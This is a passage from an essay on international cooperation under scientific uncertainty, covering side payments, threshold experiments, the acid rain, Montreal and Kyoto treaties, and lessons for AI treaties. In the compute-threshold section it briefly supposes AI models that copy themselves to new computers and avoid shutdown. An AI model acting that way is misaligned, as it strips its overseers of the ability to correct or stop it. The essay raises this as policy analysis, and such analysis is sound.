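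Governments might do better by admitting that they don't know which model is right. When both sides used an average of the ten models, a coordinated policy made the United States better off under two of them and worse off under eight. But *Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination* (Frankel 1988) describes an earlier version with eight models, in which the same approach helped under five and hurt under three. The simulations are therefore good evidence that sincere agreements can harm the parties, but poor evidence of how often they do. The economists Ghosh and Masson concluded that uncertainty about the right model strengthens the case for coordination, as long as governments recognise that they are uncertain.

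Frankel also compared the gains from coordination with the gains from using the correct model. Under three of six models, the most the United States could gain from coordination was worth about 0.1% of national output. Replacing a wrong model with the true one was often worth much more, in one case 1.55%. He suggests that ministers might do better to discuss their beliefs than to tell each other how to adjust their policies.

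The political scientist Keisuke Iida distinguishes between a country not knowing what the other side is like and not knowing what an agreement would do for the country itself. According to Kolstad, Iida argues that the second kind of uncertainty, which he calls model uncertainty, tends to hold cooperation back. Richard Cooper came to a similar view after studying two centuries of treaties on infectious disease. He found that countries cooperated only once they had largely settled how the diseases spread.

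*International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty* (Helm, 1998) drops the usual assumption that governments with the same information would hold the same beliefs. Helm thinks this assumption is especially doubtful for countries with different cultures and scientific traditions. In his model, which he applies to negotiations over sulphur pollution, countries can use uncertainty to hide their distributional interests. For example, a government that would lose money under a treaty can object to the science rather than to its losses.

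### Paying a sceptic

States that disagree about a risk can still strike a bargain. Suppose two states consider a restraint that costs each of them 4 and, if both adopt it, removes a possible loss of 100 to each. The worried state puts the chance of that loss at 20%, and the doubtful state puts it at 0.1%. By its own estimate, the worried state gains 20 − 4 = 16 from the restraint, while the doubtful state gets 0.1 − 4 = −3.9. Both are willing to sign if the worried state pays the doubtful one between 3.9 and 16. If they split the expected gain equally, the worried state pays 9.95 and each expects to be 6.05 better off.

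Economists call this a side payment, and it lets a state profit by professing doubt. Suppose the state that professes doubt privately puts the risk at 10%. The restraint is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 to it, so it would sign without a payment. If it claims to believe the risk is 0.1%, it can collect 9.95 on top of that 6.

*How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* describes a similar incentive. Deep cooperation can weaken some states' bargaining power, so the others have to compensate them. States that aren't vulnerable then have reason to claim that they are, to receive compensation or avoid providing it. The paper is about bargaining power rather than beliefs about danger, but in both cases a state benefits from a claim that others can't check.

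Suspicion can prevent a deal even when nobody is lying. Suppose the worried state can make only one offer. If it offers just over 3.9, its partner signs whether its doubt is sincere or feigned, and the worried state gains about 12.1. If it offers nothing, it gains 16 when the doubt is feigned and nothing when the doubt is sincere. Offering nothing therefore has the higher expected gain once the worried state thinks the chance of feigned doubt is above 12.1/16, or about 76%. A sincere sceptic is then offered nothing, and the two states miss a deal that both would have accepted.

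Outsiders often can't tell which kind of doubt they are facing. When President George W. Bush opposed the Kyoto climate protocol in 2001, he cited incomplete scientific knowledge. The European Commission also acknowledged uncertainties, but said the evidence justified urgent action. Kolstad says it is unclear how much this uncertainty influenced Bush's decision.

Even an honest bargain may not last. The economists Holtham and Hughes Hallett argued that a government shouldn't rely on an agreement if it thinks its partner is mistaken, because the partner will leave once it finds out. In this example, only the doubtful state has to worry about its partner leaving. If the risk is 0.1%, the worried state will discover that it has been paying for very little and stop, whereas a risk of 20% would give the doubtful state more reason to stay. If its doubts are sincere, the doubtful state should therefore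 ask for the money in advance.

### How far AI fits these models

Economists built these models for pollution and monetary policy. The veil of uncertainty helps agreement most when states start in similar positions, which they don't in AI. A government whose companies train the leading AI systems knows that a compute cap would hurt it more than it would hurt a government with no such companies. It knows much less about who will lead in fifteen years, or whose citizens an AI system beyond anyone's control would harm. Rules that take effect later may therefore be easier to agree on than immediate limits, although a state that expects to keep its lead has less reason to accept them.

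Much of the dispute over AI, like that between the sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023, also concerns the size of the danger rather than how states would share it. This is closer to the cases in which learning helps, and to Frankel and Rockett's governments with different theories, than to Na and Shin's countries, so there is little support here for delaying research on AI risk in the hope of easier talks. But research into which countries' power grids are most exposed to AI-assisted attacks could make talks harder by showing some governments that they have little to gain, unless the others are willing to pay them.

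However, states in the models learn the whole truth at once, while AI tests and incidents have so far settled little. More research may therefore change the prospects for a treaty less than the models imply.

Free-riding is harder to judge with AI. In the pollution models, a state that stays out gets cleaner air without cutting its own emissions. A state that stays out of an AI treaty might get some safety and also overtake its rivals, so the temptation could be stronger than the models suggest. But if a single uncontrolled system anywhere could harm everyone, restraint would work only if every state able to build such a system joined, much as the three-state example requires all three to join. Staying out would then bring no safety, though a state could still refuse to join until it received a payment. For misuse, partial restraint may still reduce the number of attacks, so a state outside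 the treaty can benefit from the others' restraint. These comparisons all assume that states know how much restraint is enough.

Side payments would be harder to arrange than a calculation of gains and losses implies. Kolstad thinks a climate deal in which poorer countries pay richer ones is politically impossible, even if everyone would gain. A government that paid a rival to slow its AI programme would presumably face at least as much opposition at home. If payments grew with the size of the programme, states would also have a reason to build programmes in order to be paid for giving them up. A worried government could offer advanced chips or access to its own models instead of money, but these might give the rival the capability that the government fears.

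## When nobody knows where the danger line lies

In the pollution models, each extra unit of pollution does a little more damage. Other harms arrive all at once when an activity passes a certain level, the danger line, as when a fishery collapses because boats have taken more than the stock can bear. Knowing where the line lies can remove states' temptation to free-ride, but uncertainty about its location can bring that temptation back.

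### Ten states and one line

Suppose ten states can each supply up to 20 units of restraint, and each unit lowers the supplying state's payoff by 1. If together they supply fewer than 100 units, they cross the danger line and every state's payoff falls by 30.

When everyone knows the figure and each state supplies ten units, no state wants to cut back, because one that supplied nine would save 1 and lose 30. Doing nothing is also stable, since a state acting alone can supply only 20 units, which would cost it money without preventing anything. The states therefore have a coordination problem. Each will do its part if it is confident the others will do theirs, and a treaty can provide that confidence.

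Barrett (2013) argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces" such a treaty. Applied to these ten states, his argument is that if one left, the other nine would cut their total to 80 units. The state outside would then have to supply 20, because losing 30 would be worse, so leaving would double its costs. The nine would save money by cutting their total, which makes the threat credible as long as they can commit to their figure first.

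Now suppose the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, each extra unit of restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 0.3 to the state that supplies it and 3 to the group, and the state gives up 1 to supply it. If every state supplies 15 units, they are all safe and each gives up 15. But a state that supplies nothing saves 15 and raises the risk by 15 percentage points, an expected loss to it of only 4.5. The same is true for every state, so restraint falls until nobody supplies any and each loses 30.

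Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. If the line is 100 and the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 50, a state that saves 1 by cutting back still loses 30 on average.

The states can tolerate more uncertainty about the line when the stakes are higher. With a loss of 30, an extra unit is worth at least its cost if the range is no more than 30 units wide, for example from 85 to 115. With a loss of 100, even the range from 50 to 150 is narrow enough. Governments that expect an enormous catastrophe could therefore cooperate with only a rough idea of where the line is. This result requires the range to have a definite upper end, where the states can be sure they are safe. Barrett finds that coordination normally collapses if the probabilities tail off gradually instead.

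### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this theory on students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the line, every player lost €15. Each player also held €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall.

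After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money. Before contributing, the players proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

When players knew the line was 150 chips, eight of ten groups contributed enough to reach it. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of ten groups contributed too little to have any chance of reaching it, and the tenth had a 7% chance. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference. As long as players knew where the line was, cooperation to avoid the loss was "virtually assured".

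The players who faced an uncertain line seem to have understood what the group needed. On average they proposed a total of 166 chips and pledged almost 16 each, then contributed fewer than 8. Only 18% kept their pledges, compared with 98% when the line was known.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) ran the game with three more ranges to find out how narrow the uncertainty must become. An expensive chip costs its contributor €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so contributing is worthwhile if it lowers the player's expected loss by at least that much. Dividing the €15 loss by €0.95 gives 15.8, so cooperation should be stable if the range is less than about 16 chips wide.

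| Where the line could be | Total needed for safety | Average total | Result for ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150.9 | Eight avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | Four were safe, six had a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | None avoided catastrophe |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | None avoided catastrophe |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | One had a 7% chance |

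Behaviour changed where the theory predicted. Cooperation mostly held when the danger line could be anywhere within 3% of 150 chips, but collapsed when it could be anywhere within 7% (140 to 160 chips). The best group facing the wider range contributed 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible line.

### Later experiments

An experiment in Vienna with very similar rules didn't reproduce the collapse. When the line lay between 100 and 200, groups had a 50% chance of success on average, compared with 60% when they knew the line. The Vienna players mostly kept their pledges, perhaps because they had no practice rounds where they could see others break them. With a range of 140 to 160, the average chance was 74%, but this fits the theory, which predicts stable cooperation for ranges up to about 33 chips wide because expensive chips cost only €0.50 in Vienna.

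Players also cooperate better when they can watch each other contribute over time. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, gave each member of a six-player group €40 and let them contribute over ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the line, players lost 90% of what they had left. All ten groups reached a known line of €120. When the line was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240, the average total fell to €101.4, and only two groups would have reached €120. However, a total of €100 maximizes the group's expected payoff in that version, because guarding against the highest possible lines costs too much. The average group did about as well as a perfectly cooperative one, so the lower total is weak evidence that cooperation failed.

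In another version, the players faced ambiguity because they didn't know the odds either. The average fell to €83, and the totals ranged from €26 to €118. Groups that contributed more in the first round also contributed more later, but their opening proposals were poor predictors of later contributions. When asked about fairness afterwards, 40% of players said they had contributed less than planned because others had contributed little, compared with 3% when the line was known.

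It isn't clear that ambiguity is worse than known odds. The difference in contributions was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues allowed for each group's proposals and first-round contributions. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other studies disagree about the effect of ambiguity. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, groups that knew only that a line existed cooperated about as well as groups that had a range for it. A rough estimate of the line may therefore do little to help negotiators cooperate. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reviews earlier studies which found that uncertainty can even help. In one, it helped when what the players were trying to secure was valuable enough.

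Scientists might learn more about a line as the world approaches it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at an Australian university, using almost the same ten-round game in dollars. Groups that knew the line had a 90% chance of success on average, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. For some groups, the experimenters narrowed the range without warning halfway through. Narrowing it to $84–$156 didn't help (38%), but narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61%. With only ten groups in each version, this improvement could be luck.

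Even when the range was narrow, most groups stopped near its midpoint of $120. Another $2 from each player would have made them completely safe, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much.

Learning about the line can also build trust. In Stangenberg and Xu's *You Know, So I Know!* (2025), the success rate rose by 12 percentage points when players could get private information about an uncertain line, and by another 11 when they could see whether others had done so.

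### Choosing a line for AI

Estimates of where a danger line for AI might lie span a far wider range than those used in these experiments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists strict compute caps that differ by a factor of a thousand, although such figures reflect political judgement as well as guesses about danger.

Governments already use compute thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure of 10²⁶ in an executive order by President Biden "has emerged as a standard", according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Nobody has shown that danger begins at either number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to concern regulators and what they can measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers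 disagree about whether compute thresholds are a good idea.

Governments can at least apply a compute threshold before training starts, but *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways developers can get around it: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. None of the compute rules it surveys attaches any obligation to the last method. States would also struggle to check whether a rival had kept to the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

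A capability test comes closer to measuring what governments fear. For example, they could prohibit any model that can copy itself to new computers and avoid shutdown. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Developers would find out only after training that a model had crossed the line, which may be too late to keep control of it. Governments that agreed on the line could also disagree about whether a model had crossed it, because test scores depend on the tools and the number of attempts allowed.

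States could pick a number and treat it as the danger line. People who can't work out the best answer often settle on a prominent one, as Hurlstone's groups did with $120. Suppose the ten states with a line between 50 and 150 agree to act as if it were 150. They then know how much each should do, but missing the agreed figure doesn't in itself cause a catastrophe. A state that contributes nothing still comes out 10.5 ahead, because it saves 15 and loses 4.5 from the added risk. The treaty would need a penalty larger than 10.5, such as lost trade or lost access to chips, to replace the deterrent that a known danger line would have provided.

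In climate talks in 2009, governments agreed to limit warming to 2°C, although Hurlstone and colleagues point out that this is not a scientifically established danger line. Within a year, some were discussing 1.5°C. Governments then pledged smaller emissions cuts than the target required.

A limit based on experience might need less enforcement. In the model in *Threatening Thresholds?* (Diekert 2015), users of a shared resource don't know where the danger line is, but they know that their present level of use is safe. If what they already have is valuable enough, the fear of losing it keeps each of them from taking more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly bases its compute cap on existing models, which indicate how much compute appears safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a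 third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

This seems a better basis for a limit than a round number, but the analogy is imperfect. Diekert's danger line is fixed, whereas better algorithms make the same amount of compute more dangerous each year. Developers also keep training larger models while governments negotiate, so the highest level that appears safe keeps rising until something goes wrong. A government that expects wealth or military superiority from more capable AI may not value what it has now enough to stay at that level.

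### If there is no single line

AI may not have a danger line. Ecologists have debated whether nature has such thresholds. Rural 21 reports that a team led by Helmut Hillebrand analysed more than 4,600 field experiments and found little evidence of them, and that a focus on tipping points may lead policymakers to overlook gradual damage. Harm from the misuse of AI could also grow gradually, with each improvement in models allowing somewhat more attacks. The ordinary pollution models would then apply, and states would be tempted to free-ride however much they knew about the risks.

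A line is more plausible for loss of control, but it would move as defences and algorithms improved. Believing in a line that doesn't exist is risky because states may treat everything below it as safe, but the belief could also make them more careful. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain line than when they faced none.

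In most of these games, players who contribute more can make up for those who contribute too little, which may not be true of efforts to prevent loss of control. The Vienna experiment included a version in which each of the ten players had to reach the line individually. When the line was known to be 15 chips each, nine of ten groups succeeded. When it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, the average chance of success was 15%, largely because a small minority contributed little or nothing. So even if Barrett and Dannenberg overstated the harm that uncertainty does to shared efforts, uncertainty could still be very damaging if preventing loss of control requires every party to do enough.

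### A few powerful states

Only a few states can build the most capable AI systems, which could make cooperation easier. Suppose the ten states merge into two blocs of five, so that each bloc would lose 150 in a catastrophe. If the danger line is still anywhere from 50 to 150, one more unit of restraint is now worth 1.5 to the bloc that supplies it and still costs 1. It is therefore stable for each bloc to supply 75 units, but it is also stable for both to do nothing.

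But this calculation leaves out the temptation to overtake a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that joint restraint can still be stable because racing is so dangerous, even for the winner. In their example, each country gets 5 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country therefore loses by breaking a joint pause, but it still has reason to fear pausing alone.

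*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that such trust is enough to prevent a race only if both states fear catastrophe sufficiently. If they fear a rival's lead more, both race. Governments that disagree about how great the danger is may therefore disagree about whether trust is enough, even if they accept the same danger line.

### From students to governments

Most of the evidence on danger lines comes from students playing for small sums. Barrett and Dannenberg note that eleven of the twelve earlier studies they list also used students. Governments have expert advisers, years to negotiate and far more to lose. They also differ in wealth and power and disagree about the size of the loss, whereas the players started with identical resources and were usually told how large the loss would be.

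These differences make the success rates a poor forecast of what governments would do. The incentive to cut back in the ten-state example is more general, because it comes from the costs and probabilities rather than from who is playing. But governments can change those costs by writing penalties for broken pledges into a treaty, whereas the players had no way to punish someone who broke one.

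## Environmental treaties signed before the science was settled

Governments have sometimes limited an activity before scientists could tell them how much of it was safe. They did so with sulphur emissions in 1985 and with chemicals that deplete the ozone layer in 1987. They agreed on much weaker limits for greenhouse gases, although by then they had better evidence that people were causing the problem.

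### Acid rain

In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén linked the growing acidity of rain and lakes to sulphur dioxide emissions across Europe. But most members of an air-pollution committee at the OECD, a group of industrialised countries, thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd et al., 2019) recounts how the Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had travelled between continents. Eleven countries then studied the pollution together and drew up "blame matrices", which estimated how much sulphur each country sent to the others. In 1977 they concluded that emissions from neighbouring countries measurably worsened the air in every European country.

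In November 1979, 32 governments and the European Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. They knew that sulphur crossed borders but still disagreed about how much. They could sign anyway because the convention required little of them. Parties promised to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce" air pollution, with no set percentage or deadline for the cuts, according to the text in UNECE's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015).

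The convention was more specific about measurement, building on EMEP, a European monitoring programme started in 1977. The parties recognised a need for comparable methods at their monitoring stations, shared emissions data, and regular review of the models used to trace sulphur from one country to another. In 1984, with United Nations funding about to end, they agreed on a protocol that required yearly contributions from its parties in the monitored area. Britain joined the protocol, and so helped pay for evidence about its own pollution while resisting limits on it.

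Pressure for binding cuts grew after 1980, when the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was damaging forest soils. Grennfelt and colleagues describe the alarms that followed as often exaggerated, and researchers struggled to show that acid rain was the only cause of the damage. West Germany had blocked earlier proposals for specific controls but now changed sides. In their 1983 survey, *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, Wetstone and Rosencranz found that governments generally responded according to how badly the problem hurt them at home.

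### Why everyone cut by 30%

In March 1984 nine West European states and Canada pledged to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels. Others joined this "30 Percent Club", and 21 states signed a protocol in Helsinki in July 1985 that made the cut binding, with a deadline of 1993. A party could instead cut the sulphur it sent across its borders by 30%.

The negotiators did not derive the percentage cut from a model of the damage. Albin (1993), in *Negotiating the Acid Rain Problem in Europe*, notes that they had no objective way to choose the percentage, the base year or the deadline. Parson and Zeckhauser (1993), in *Equal Measures and Fair Burdens*, explain why negotiators so often settle on flat cuts, which require the same percentage from every state. Separate targets for 21 states would require agreement on 21 numbers, while a flat cut requires agreement on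 only one. A government that demands a deeper flat cut must also make it, which discourages extreme demands. Once everyone expects the same figure, a state that asks for a slightly easier one risks reopening the whole negotiation.

Ministers can also argue at home that an equal cut is fair, which is easiest when nobody knows the other countries' costs. Not knowing these costs helped here in much the same way as the veil of uncertainty does, because opponents could not easily show how unequal the burden was.

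However, a flat cut is inefficient. Parson and Zeckhauser report that in later modelling, the best sulphur cuts ranged from as little as 2% for some countries to more than 80% for others. Twelve countries pledged in 1988 to cut nitrogen oxides by 30%, and one study estimated that the cost of removing a further tonne ranged from under 300 German marks to over 8,000.

Poland, the United States and Britain, three large exporters of acid rain, refused to sign the sulphur protocol. Poland said it lacked the technology. The other two wanted an earlier base year, which would have credited them with cuts made before 1980 and left them with little or nothing more to do.

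British officials also doubted that acidification was a serious problem in their own country. This fits Helm's reading that governments used scientific uncertainty to hide their interest in who would pay. But the argument about base years was openly about who would pay, so Britain and the United States did not hide that interest well. Officials may also have been sincere in their doubts. A minister whose own forests are dying will probably find the science more persuasive than one who sees no damage, so Wetstone and Rosencranz's pattern would appear whether or not officials were sincere.

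InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, reports that all 21 parties met the protocol's target of a 30% cut and that together they cut emissions by more than 50% between 1980 and 1993. It is unclear how much of this reduction the protocol caused. Several governments had decided on the 30% cut before they signed, and Grennfelt and colleagues attribute most of the decline in Eastern Europe to the collapse of its industry around 1990.

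In 1994 the parties agreed on a second sulphur protocol, with a different target for each country. They based the protocol on critical loads, the amounts of pollution that ecosystems can absorb without observable harm. Patt notes in *Transboundary Air Pollution* that Germany promised a cut of 87% and Greece one of 4%. The parties could bargain in this detail because they had spent years mapping which areas were sensitive and modelling where the sulphur went.

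### Two ozone treaties in thirty months

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on the problem but set no limits on CFCs. Benedick, who was the chief US negotiator on ozone, calls the convention "essentially merely a plea for more research" in *Contrasting Approaches* (1999).

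Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Vienna Convention came before this discovery, although a United Nations handbook (2018) gives the impression that the discovery prompted it. The ozone hole alarmed the public but did not settle the science. Researchers had predicted a slow thinning elsewhere and could think of explanations for the hole that did not involve CFCs, and in 1986 the hole shrank. The researchers advised Benedick to leave the hole out of his case, because the case would suffer badly if CFCs turned out not to be responsible.

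Other evidence had also become less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences had once predicted an ozone loss of about 16%, but by 1983 its estimate was 2–4%. Throughout the talks, according to Benedick, negotiators had no evidence that CFCs had depleted the ozone layer or that anyone had suffered harm as a result. They relied on theory and computer models, which about 150 scientists had reviewed in an international assessment published in 1986.

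Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before an expert panel attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs in March 1988. Industrialised countries were to cut CFCs in stages to half their 1986 level by the end of the century, and developing countries had ten more years.

The 50% figure was a compromise too. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency had said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, while scientists at the chemical company DuPont had recommended holding production at its existing level. Under the original text of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties could also cancel the final reduction to 50% by a two-thirds vote.

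Benedick gives two main reasons for signing before there was proof. CFCs stay in the atmosphere so long that the ozone layer would take decades to recover, which made delay risky. The United States also campaigned hard for limits, and once Japan and the Soviet Union came to support them, the European Community was isolated.

The United States had already made some of the cheapest cuts in CFCs by banning most CFC aerosols in the 1970s, but the Montreal Protocol gave it no credit for them. It joined anyway, although it had refused a flat cut in sulphur emissions at Helsinki over a similar grievance. Evidently, a government can accept an unfair base year if it wants the treaty.

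### Industry, substitutes and trade

DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, backed international limits on them in September 1986. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that profit was a large part of the reason. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers wouldn't pay that while CFCs were available, so the company needed governments to create the market. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and they accepted only limits that left room for growth.

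People still disagree about whether the substitutes for CFCs were ready. Dialogue Earth says that technology made political action possible, noting that in 1980 DuPont patented a process for making the leading alternative. Benedick says that replacements were unavailable for nearly all uses in 1987.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested these accounts by counting the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes and comparing them with counts for chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. After the protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%, though a second statistical method gave increases of 135% and 180%. Both counts climbed gradually, and the increase in patents became statistically significant only in 1989. This is evidence against the idea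 that companies had been hiding finished inventions, which would probably have led to a burst of patents straight after the signing.

Both sides of the dispute are partly right. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic and adapt them to thousands of products. In 1987, governments could reasonably expect substitutes, since the industry had conceded that it could develop them within about five years. Governments could also make some early cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and using them more efficiently.

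The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban imports of goods those countries made with CFCs. This made free-riding less attractive. In the earlier pollution example with ten states, a fifth member gains 0.7 by leaving, so it would stay if it would lose more than 0.7 in trade. The penalty is larger when most of a country's trading partners have joined, which gives the remaining countries a reason to join too.

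Developing countries received help as well as threats. From 1990, a special fund covered their extra costs of replacing CFCs. India had expanded its CFC production, hoping to supply its neighbours, but they switched to the newer technology, leaving India with factories it didn't need.

### How a vote tightens Montreal's limits

Normally a government is bound by a stricter treaty limit only if it ratifies the change. The Montreal Protocol has a quicker procedure, called adjustment, for chemicals that it already controls:

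1. Expert panels periodically assess the science, the available technology and the costs.
2. On the basis of these assessments, a party proposes a stricter limit or an earlier deadline. The treaty's secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change as a last resort by a two-thirds majority, under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*.
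4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under a clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

A proposal can fail even if two-thirds of the parties vote for it. At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the large users. In 1990 the parties replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties, according to UNEP's text of the London Amendment. Suppose 60 developing countries and 40 others vote. A proposal needs 67 votes, including at least 31 from the first group and 21 from the second. If all 60 developing countries and seven others vote for it, it fails because it lacks a majority in the second group.

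The parties first used the procedure in June 1990, when they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the original CFCs by 2000. The new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In 1992 they brought the phase-out deadline forward to 1996.

To control a new chemical, the parties must use the slower amendment procedure, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In Parson and Zeckhauser's list from 1993, 92 countries were bound by the protocol but only 20 by the 1990 amendments. The sulphur protocol had no faster procedure, so its parties had to negotiate a new treaty to require cuts of more than 30%, and that treaty took four years from signature to come into force.

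The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure let governments agree to a modest limit in 1987 and tighten it later if the danger proved worse. It also bound them to future limits even if they voted against them. They could withdraw, but would then face the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members. Within a decade, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%, and the United Nations expects the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of this century.

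### More evidence, weaker limits

Some governments hoped to repeat this success with greenhouse gases. More than 150 governments signed the climate convention in 1992, but its target for industrialised countries was only an "aim of returning" emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States had opposed firm targets as premature given the state of the science. Parson and Zeckhauser describe the final wording as so ambiguous that each side could claim to have won.

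The evidence then improved, and in 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, drawing on more than two thousand researchers, concluded that there was "a discernible human influence on global climate". The negotiators at Montreal had worked without such a finding about CFCs. Yet in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions by only 5.2% from 1990 levels, on average over 2008–2012. Their combined emissions were already about that low, largely because of the economic collapse in Eastern Europe.

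Benedick cites an estimate that even full compliance with the Kyoto Protocol would have delayed a doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level by less than ten years. He complains that Kyoto's targets had no scientific or economic basis, but the 30% cut for sulphur and the 50% cut for CFCs weren't derived from the science either. Treaties don't seem to fail because their targets are arbitrary.

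The US Senate voted 95–0 in 1997 against any protocol without "meaningful participation" by developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005 without the United States.

### Did cost matter more than certainty?

These cases suggest that governments care more about what limits will cost and how many countries must accept them than about scientific certainty.

| Agreement | Evidence when states signed | Expected cost | States whose cooperation mattered most | Limit |
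|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur protocol, 1985 | Sulphur crosses borders, but the extent of the damage is disputed | Substantial, mainly for fuel and power plants | European polluters | 30% cut |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Theory and models, with the cause of the ozone hole unknown | Low at first, uncertain later | A few producers, and later everyone | 50% cut, later a ban |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Signs of human influence, but the dangerous level is unknown | High, across whole economies | The largest industrialised and developing countries | About 5%, for industrialised countries only |

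Scientific certainty alone can't explain why some treaties were stricter than others. Between Vienna and Montreal, governments went from no limits to a 50% cut without learning what had caused the ozone hole. They agreed to smaller cuts at Kyoto, even though they knew more about the problem they were addressing.

Cost better explains the different outcomes of the CFC and climate treaties. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, whereas transport, industry and electricity all depended on fossil fuels. To meet its Kyoto target, the United States would have had to cut emissions to roughly 25–30% below their projected level. The number of countries seems less important in itself, because CFC limits also eventually had to include developing countries, and a grace period and a fund were enough to bring them in. The same approach would have been far more expensive for coal.

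This explanation has two problems. First, the costs were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. In the 1980s industry warned that restrictions on CFCs would jeopardise nearly $400 billion of investment, and weeks before the final talks many well-informed observers expected no agreement. Second, if Dugoua is right that the treaty prompted the research, the treaty itself helped make substitutes cheap, and a government that waited for cheap substitutes before signing might have waited a long time.

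Evidence still mattered in two of the cases. West Germany changed its position on sulphur when it found damage in its own forests, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol voted for a complete ban only after scientists had blamed CFCs for the ozone hole. Work on substitutes was also increasing at the time of that vote, so it is hard to say whether the science or the substitutes influenced it more. Climate negotiators knew that people were warming the planet but didn't know what level of warming would be dangerous, so someone who thinks certainty matters could argue that they lacked the kind they needed. There are too few cases to rule that out.

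### What carries over to AI

AI negotiations would be more like those for the Montreal Protocol than those for the Kyoto Protocol in one respect, because only a few states and companies can build the most capable systems. The Montreal Protocol is also a precedent for signing without proof of harm when the first step is affordable and the parties can revise it.

Measurement would be harder under an AI treaty. A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whoever releases it, but a given amount of computation produces more capable models each year. Sweden could also detect other countries' sulphur on its own territory. AI training leaves no deposits abroad, so a government needs inspections, intelligence or the developer's own reports to learn what a rival is training.

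An even larger difference is in the prospects for substitutes. Refrigerator buyers didn't care which coolant their refrigerators used. For the misuse of AI, safeguards that block only dangerous requests might serve as a partial substitute. For loss of control, the substitute would be an equally capable system that people can reliably correct or stop, and nobody knows how long that would take to develop. Companies with the best safeguards might support requiring them of everyone, as DuPont supported limits on CFCs, but their competitors would probably be as suspicious of them as European chemical producers were of DuPont.

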